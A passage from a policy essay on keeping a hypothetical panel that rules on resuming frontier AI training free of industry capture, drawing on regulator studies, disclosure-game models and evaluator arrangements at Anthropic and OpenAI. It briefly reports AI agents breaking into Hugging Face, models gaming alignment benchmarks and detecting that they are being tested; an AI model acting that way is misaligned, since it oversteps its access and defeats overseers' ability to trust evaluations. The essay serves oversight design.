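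Ed deHaan and three co-authors found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator. Their 2015 article covered 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher, judged by how much of investors' losses they recovered, whether they named the chief executive and whether criminal charges followed. The exception was the SEC's Washington office, where there was some evidence of leniency.

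The difference probably comes from what the next employer wants in a new hire. A patent examiner decides largely alone, in files that few outsiders read, and a law firm benefits immediately from each approval. An SEC lawyer argues in court against skilled opponents. A firm hiring her to defend bankers wants someone who has shown she can win, and it usually gains little from leniency in a case that is already over.

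Both motives can operate in one person. Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) studied Moody's analysts who rated complex securities in the 2000s. Those who later joined investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, but not when they rated securities that their future employers had underwritten.

A tester on the resumption panel's staff who found a flaw that everyone else had missed would show her skill to every developer, much like an SEC trial lawyer. A member who decides whether an unfinished test counts as a pass is closer to a patent examiner, because she can do an applicant a favour but can't demonstrate skill by doing so. The panel could encourage testers to build their careers on finding flaws by publishing findings under their names. But there are few frontier developers, so almost any likely employer would also be an applicant, and a member could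 please one of them by being hard on its rivals. She might also hope to run an institute that campaigns for a longer halt, which would give her a reason to find danger.

### Old loyalties and live shares

Past employment in an industry seems to have only a modest effect on how regulators vote. William Gormley found in 1979 that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who had worked in broadcasting voted with the industry somewhat more often than other members did, but that political party predicted votes better. Former employees also know a company's weak points, and some have left in protest. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. A panel that excluded all former employees would lose its best-informed sceptics as well as people still loyal to the company.

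Kokotajlo's departure also showed how a company can keep influence over former staff. In its exit papers at the time, OpenAI threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from the promise. A panel member bound by such terms could have lost her savings by writing an honest report that criticised the company.

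American drug regulation offers good data on financial interests, because the outside experts who advise the FDA vote in public and declare their ties. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 of these experts between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it compared with members who had no ties, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes vote to about 60%. Members who sat on that company's advisory board but not on a competitor's had about five times the odds, which would raise 50% to 83%.

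Members with interests in both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no interests. On a resumption panel, such interests would offset each other only in some rulings. A member with shares in every developer might gain on one holding and lose on another when the panel ruled on a single developer's application to train a model, but her shares could all rise together if the panel raised the ceiling for everyone.

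Options need separate treatment because their value swings more, in percentage terms, than that of the shares. When a share trades at $100, using an option to buy it for $90 would bring in $10. If a ruling lifts the share to $120, the same option would bring in $30, so a 20% rise in the share price triples the payoff. A declaration that lists only the current value of a member's holdings would not show this, or which ruling would benefit the member. A halt that protects the leading developer, for example, could raise the value of its shares.

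### Friends in the same building

James Kwak, an American law professor, argued in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book that regulators can be influenced without being rewarded. He argued that this "cultural capture" had helped to make financial regulators too trusting before the 2008 crisis. He suggested that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Cultural capture is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may have been persuaded by a good argument. It may also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, since it can happen without any company intending it.

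There is some evidence that ties to the firms being overseen affect oversight. Yuyan Guan and colleagues reported in 2016 that Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to approve its accounts, especially when the client was in financial trouble. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had failed to act on the banks' problems. Staff described a habit of deferring to the banks, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

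In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. He named METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

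METR had already disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some developers' staff. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges points out that auditors would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people whose accounts they were checking. By that standard, METR would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees to examine a company of thousands, that it accepts free use of the models it studies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

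METR's stated rules cover money more thoroughly than friendship. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free model access. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess.

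Gyges makes a strong case that METR would fail an auditor's test of independence, but does not show that a friendship changed a finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers slight evidence against that. It states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which an evaluator eager to please would have played down. The auditor's test is still more useful to a resumption panel than a search for altered findings, because the panel would have to choose its examiners before anyone could check their findings. The panel could not realistically exclude everyone with friends in the industry, but it could ask examiners which developers their friends and partners work for and assign them to different developers.

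### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025 and notes that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025). Professions often write their own ethical codes, but they tend to go easier on their members than outsiders would.

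One outsider, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, described people moving freely between developers, charities and the Forum's member organisations. People involved with the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read its roughly 19 pages and published a list of gaps, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly and says that the developer under examination must not control them. But its checklist asks only whether staff "simultaneously work" for that developer or a direct competitor. Other codes go further on the ties in question:

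| Tie | What AEF-1 requires | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator left the developer last year | No specific question | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| The evaluator is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question | US officials may not work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job |
| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | Disclosure of the stake | Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competitor discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |

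Bak-Coleman gives real examples of ties between evaluators and developers. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Its checklist did not mention his recent employer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

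Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy, so he was unlikely to be lenient toward the company. The job talks are more worrying, because Tabakovic and Wollmann, Cornaggia and colleagues, and Kempf all found distortion in cases that affected a future employer. METR disclosed the talks, as AEF-1's general clause on conflicts would suggest, so readers could discount the assessment.

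People are bad at discounting biased advice, however. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who could see it better. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16. Those paid more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they also had to disclose this incentive. The volunteers corrected for only part of the bias. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

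The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, says that developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, seems to fail the condition on business because it is also a large customer. The rule on rewards would prohibit an explicit job offer in return for a good report, but would not cover an evaluator's unspoken hope of a job. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), an individual evaluator's own policy, also bars pay that depends on the outcome and requires anyone with a financial interest to step aside.

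### Industry experts on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied heavily on industry specialists for expert advice. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the committees beneath it included engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits these committees with much of the treaty's success. They reported that users could give up the chemicals sooner than most governments had thought. In 1992 the governments brought forward the end of production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996 for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and to 1994 for halons, which firefighters used.

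Several conditions kept the engineers honest. Many worked for customers of the chemical industry, such as electronics companies, which cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent and didn't want to keep buying it if something else worked. The Canadian company Northern Telecom had stopped using the solvent by early 1992 and reported saving more than it spent on the change. An expert who insisted that no replacement existed might be sitting beside a competitor who had already switched. CFC producers could also profit from a ban. DuPont, the largest, had substitutes to develop and sell, and a ban would remove the cheaper CFCs they competed with. Governments had also decided to phase the chemicals down before they asked the panel how quickly it could be done, and they kept the decisions for themselves.

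Progress was slower where these conditions were weaker. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil and had no single replacement for it. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. These exemptions do not prove that the experts were biased, because the governments granted them and some growers may have had no alternative.

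Frontier AI has rival companies, but they would not always check one another. If Google applied to train a model, Anthropic's engineers would have good reason to look for flaws in its safeguards, and might even invent some. If the panel were deciding whether to end the halt for everyone, both companies might want the same decision. No substitute for frontier training is as profitable as the substitutes for CFCs were, although a developer with a very good safety technique could gain if the panel made it compulsory. The evidence is also harder to judge, because an engineer can see whether a circuit board is clean, but a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly later.

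The ozone panel's mistakes were also easier to correct, because governments could exempt companies that had trouble replacing a solvent. A resumption panel could therefore copy the ozone panel's technical committees, with rivals and customers on them, but keep committee members from voting on whether training resumes. Security teams at banks and hospitals would be particularly useful on these committees, because they depend on safe models but do not train them.

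### Waiting periods, sales and stepping aside

The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for the companies they regulated, but an employer can wait until it ends. José Manuel Barroso left the presidency of the European Commission in the autumn of 2014, when the period was 18 months, and Goldman Sachs announced his appointment in July 2016, about two months after it had ended. The Commission later extended the period to two years, and to three for its presidents. If a member of the expert body discounts future income by 20% a year, a two-year wait reduces the value of a promised job by only 36%.

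Officials take restrictions on their later employment seriously. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, uses US federal payroll records to study restrictions that apply only above a certain salary. In the agencies with the broadest powers and the closest contact with well-paid industries, about a third of regulators appeared to hold their pay below the threshold, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. A resumption panel should therefore apply its rule to everyone who can affect a ruling, whatever their salary.

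Revolving-door restrictions can also deter good candidates. Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states in 2011 and found that utility commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to move to private companies afterwards, but also had less expertise. The loss of expertise could be worse in AI, because much of a researcher's knowledge may be out of date after two years away from frontier work.

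American audit law puts more of the burden on the company. Since 2002, an accounting firm has been barred from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. A resumption panel could similarly impose a one-year wait for the next ruling on any developer that hired one of its members or examiners. A developer in a hurry would not accept that delay to hire an engineer, and the examiner could still work anywhere else. The rule would also have to cover jobs with the developer's investors and partners. It would do little to deter a company that was content with the halt, so members would still need an ordinary waiting period before joining a developer.

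Paid leave makes such a period fairer. Former European commissioners receive between 40% and 65% of their salary for up to two years. Suppose, using invented but generous figures, that a panel has fifteen members on six-year terms, pays each $400,000 a year, and continues their full salary for two years after they leave. On average, five former members would be on leave at any time, costing $2 million a year, or 0.4% of a $500 million budget. Leave for technical staff would cost more because there are more of them. Neither payment would match what a developer could offer, but former members could teach or do independent research without worrying about living expenses.

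Members can remove a financial interest by selling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies whose securities its staff may not own, and federal officials who must sell assets can usually postpone the tax on their gains. Pham-Kanter's findings suggest that such sales should reduce bias, though members who sell may still have friends at the company or later work there. Selling is harder for AI specialists, because many hold shares in private companies that restrict sales, or options that lapse if they leave. The panel could require them to sell before they take their seats, with an independent buyer ready to pay a price set by an outside valuer. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner how, would help only after the trustee had sold the original shares, because until then the member would know what she owned.

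Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a particular case, keeps more expertise on the body than exclusion does, but it matters mainly when the vote is close. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees for a 2006 article. Removing the votes of members with conflicts of interest would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would never have changed which side had the majority. Strict rules also leave seats empty. In 2012, after the FDA complained that it had trouble finding qualified advisers, Congress loosened its 2007 limits on the use of experts with conflicts.

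On a resumption panel, recusals could favour the halt. If approval needs nine votes out of fifteen and six members step aside, the remaining nine must all agree. Someone who wanted to block a restart could then search for old consulting contracts among the likely supporters to force their recusal. Substitute members, chosen in advance by the same method as the regular members, would keep the number of voters constant and remove this incentive.

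These rules do little about friendship or a shared outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, partly to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Each departing inspector takes away years of knowledge about a plant that may run for decades. Developers change their methods every few months, so a resumption panel could move its examiners every year or two and lose much less useful knowledge.

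## Dependence on developers and states for evidence

Even panel members who own no shares and want no favours would depend on developers for evidence, because the developer that trained a model knows the most about it. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which the regulated party knows facts that the regulator needs and cannot easily check. Without lying, a developer can show the panel its better test results before the vote and the rest afterwards, redact passages as trade secrets, and hint that an unfriendly panel will see less next time. Governments can do the same with their intelligence about secret training elsewhere.

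### How much a biased report can tell

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an expert with a stake in a decision can credibly tell the person who makes it. Nobody can check the expert's message, and it affects both sides only through the decision. To apply the paper's standard example to a training halt, suppose that a model's safety is a number s between 0 and 1, that every value is equally likely, and that only the developer knows s. The panel wants to permit an amount of training equal to s. The developer wants it to permit s + b, where b measures the developer's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the amount permitted and the amount it wants.

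Suppose b = 0.1. If the panel believed every report, a developer whose model stood at 0.5 would claim 0.6. The panel would expect this and subtract 0.1, the developer would exaggerate further, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. Vaguer reports can stay informative, because a developer can exaggerate them only by a large amount. Suppose the developer reports only "low", which the panel takes to mean below 0.3, or "high", which it takes to mean above 0.3. The panel then acts on the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.25 would like the panel to act on 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly reports "low". A developer at 0.35 would like the panel to act on 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it honestly reports "high". The split has to fall at 0.3, because a developer there would like the panel to act on 0.4, which is halfway between the two midpoints.

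With more messages, the same condition holds at every border and makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges fill the scale when Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since w must be greater than zero, N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Developer's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Panel's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
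| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the panel's estimate and the truth. When b is 0.25 or more, the developer sends the same message whatever the truth is, so the panel learns nothing from it.

If the panel could not check any of a developer's safety report, a developer with a bias of 0.1 could convey only "low" or "high", even in a report of hundreds of pages. The ranges are widest at the safe end of the scale, where a panel considering a restart most needs detail. "High" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so if the agreement requires 0.9, the panel cannot tell whether the developer has met it.

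Developers' real reports are probably more informative than those in the model, because a developer caught lying risks lawsuits and its reputation. But the panel would not know how biased each developer was. A leading developer that profited from the halt might want its own models to look dangerous, and its reports would then be least precise when the danger was greatest. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that, in a similar model, consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if their biases are opposed. A panel would learn little from three developers that all wanted to restart, and more from one of them and a well-informed critic who wanted the halt to last.

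### Evidence that can be checked

The result changes if the developer can prove its number, even if it may stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why the panel would then take silence as a sign of a low number. Suppose the panel treated every silent developer as average, at 0.5. Developers above 0.5 would show their evidence. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent.

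This works only if the panel knows that the evidence exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed the case in which a silent company may have nothing to show. If the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, any developer with a result below about 0.41 does better by keeping quiet. If the panel is 90% sure that the developer has a result, only those with results below about 0.24 do. Compulsory testing and disclosure remove the excuse that there is no result to report.

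Antidepressant trials show how much selective reporting can distort the evidence. For a 2008 article, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what had appeared in journals. The FDA, which received all the results, judged 38 trials positive. Journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

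AI developers can't yet prove that a system is safe the way a drug company can prove a trial result. Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. The evidence a panel can check is mostly records, such as the code, the computation used and the transcripts of what a model did. These records limit what a developer can claim, though experts may still disagree about what they show.

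### METR at Anthropic

The fullest test of such access took place in 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

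The terms were better than those METR had worked under before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it gave up the veto but could still redact. For the November report, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would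 be ideal.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of what makes training efficient would help rivals and, during a halt, anyone training in secret. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and readers could not tell the difference. Heavy redaction can be avoided. When METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, it stated that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

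Another part of the evidence was never collected because Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the November assessment. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the question. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation faces this pressure even if the developer makes no threat.

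The work also showed how much a developer can leave out of a public report without writing anything false. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR read both versions and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

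A resumption panel could insist on the unredacted text, but its members would come from rival states. The American and Chinese governments would hardly want each other's experts to learn their developers' training methods. The panel could let a small team from the rival states read the text on the developer's premises and report only whether it supported the developer's claims. The other members would then rely on that team much as the public relied on METR. For some conclusions, a legislature could compel disclosure instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

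### The terms at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators, and the terms were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The published terms differ mainly in what the developer can keep out of a report:

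| Evaluator and developer | Time inside | Limits on publication | What the evaluator may reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
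| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would severely hamper a resumption panel, which would mainly be concerned with unreleased models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who see all the evidence will belong to the organisation under examination. Goodfire's work is even more internal in purpose, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

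Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

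Limits on an evaluator's access can determine the result before the evaluation starts. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. A busy panel could easily read "we found no evidence of this" as reassurance when the evaluator lacked the access to find any.

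Delayed publication is harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if this period ran past a resumption decision, the panel's members would vote without the finding, so the panel would have to receive it immediately, even if the public had to wait.

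### What Boeing told its regulator

A regulator that is short of engineers may let the company check its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

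The FAA could choose which work to keep for itself, but it relied on what Boeing told it to make that choice. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, partly because a new system would attract closer scrutiny. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful but did not update the safety assessment it had given the FAA, although some FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

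An official committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation defended delegation in January 2020, concluding that the system was effective and that more direct FAA involvement would not necessarily have made the aircraft safer. American airlines had become extremely safe under this system. It failed because the FAA did not know where to look. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and by giving the FAA more control over the employees who act for it. A resumption panel could fail in the same way as the FAA. If a developer described a new training method as a routine update, the panel's few experts would spend their time on something else.

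### Deference at the New York Fed

Bank examiners, unlike METR, have the legal power to demand documents. The New York Fed's examiners still deferred to the banks, and a 2009 report by David Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 among a group of new specialists and was assigned to examine Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

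In January 2012, the examiners discussed a deal that would help the Spanish bank Santander look stronger to its regulators. Segarra's superior considered it legal but "shady". The examiners planned to ask Goldman why it had not sought the Fed's approval, which the contract appeared to require, but at the meeting they raised the point only mildly. Afterwards, one of them worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested assuring the bank that their curiosity was not criticism. The examiners were behaving as if Goldman were doing them a favour by disclosing information they had a right to.

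The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed cited her performance, and the courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling why she was dismissed. The recordings cover only one examiner's time at one bank, so they cannot show how common such deference was. But they suggest why a right of access is less useful than it looks. A large company can hand over every document an examiner requests and still make the examiner's work much harder by not explaining what the documents mean.

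### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

A panel would also need to know whether anyone was training in secret, and for this it would probably depend on governments. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had no satellites or spies of its own. The United States flew reconnaissance aircraft for it, and governments lent it most of its inspectors. Governments also gave it information about Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium, which were far more than the country's hospitals could use. This information helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

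UNSCOM's suppliers had aims of their own. In early 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence services had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden equipment in its monitoring system to listen to Iraqi military communications. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstruction, and the report made the charge look justified. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and they never went back. The successor body, which the Security Council set up in December 1999, employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return.

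Hans Blix said in 2003 that his inspectors in Iraq had found anything at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence services, and weapons of mass destruction at none. The governments that supplied the tips may well have believed them. But a government can also choose when to share what it knows with a resumption panel. The US government might withhold signs of a covert Chinese project, then share them a year later when American developers wanted to restart training. The panel could record every tip, who gave it, how old it was and whether it proved correct. This would at least expose a supplier whose tips were usually wrong or suspiciously well timed. Commercial satellite images could provide an independent check on large data centres, but they would not show what the chips inside were computing.

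### Rights of access and tests of one's own

The founders could write the panel's access into the treaty, but the form of that access matters because states rarely use rights that require an open accusation. Since 1997, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been able to demand a sudden "challenge inspection" of another member, and none ever has. Routine rights work better. American nuclear regulations give the government's resident inspectors the same immediate access to a plant as its regular employees, and forbid the operator's staff to announce that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A similar clause for AI would cover internal messages, training records and conversations with staff that the developer has not approved, and would not let the developer cancel a check partway through.

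Developers could refuse METR without losing much, but they would have much more to lose by refusing a panel whose approval they needed to train. The panel would have this leverage only over applicants. It could not make a state that was training in secret cooperate by withholding a permit, because that state would not be applying for one.

An inspectorate with its own laboratory can catch a false declaration even when the state controls the site. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times over a longer period. North Korea then refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, so the agency knew that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing.

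A panel would need its own engineers and enough secure computing power to rerun a developer's tests and invent new ones. It would also need saved copies of the model from different stages of training and logs of how the developer's own staff had used it, because tests on the finished model would not be enough. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because it arose much earlier in development. Models can also detect that they are being tested.

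### Rotation and whistleblowers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its resident inspectors to rotate, and research outside the nuclear industry gives this practice some support. In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published a study of almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the audits. But a new inspector knows less and needs more explanation from the developer's staff, so rotation can increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. The commission usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at a plant, which lets one stay when the other moves.

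Stationing inspectors at plants and rotating them did not prevent a failure of oversight at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had missed the corrosion for years, and the operator had misled the commission about its own inspections. The previous autumn, staff had wanted the plant to shut down for a check by the end of 2001, but the commission did not count the missing inspection against the operator and let the plant run until February. The commission's inspector general later found that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the operator's costs.

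Employees often know what inspectors miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in a 2010 article. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 7% for the SEC. In health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%. Most of the employees who were identified said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. People who work in AI fear similar retaliation, and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) cites OpenAI's latest dismissals as evidence of the risk.

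Apollo's terms at OpenAI would deter most whistleblowers, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation. A panel would need a confidential channel that no developer could monitor, legal protection in every member state, and perhaps money for people who lost their careers. It would also have to check whistleblowers' claims, since an employee could be mistaken or could exaggerate a danger to prolong the halt. Protection would be hardest to guarantee in a state project, where telling a foreign inspector about training could count as espionage.

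### When evidence is missing

The last safeguard is a rule that missing evidence counts against resumption. If a developer redacts a test, cancels a check or refuses an interview, the panel assumes the result was bad. The rule applies Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, and it would have changed Anthropic's incentives when the company dropped the check on its computing power. The panel also does not have to prove bad faith.

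Iraq shows how such a rule can go wrong. UNSCOM required Iraq to account for its old weapons, but Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 and lacked full records. Its earlier lies made suspicion reasonable. But after the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, so inspectors had spent years demanding proof that may not have existed. Iraq also had less reason to search for that proof after March 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. A party's failure to provide evidence is a sign that the evidence is unfavorable only if the party would have benefited from providing favorable evidence.

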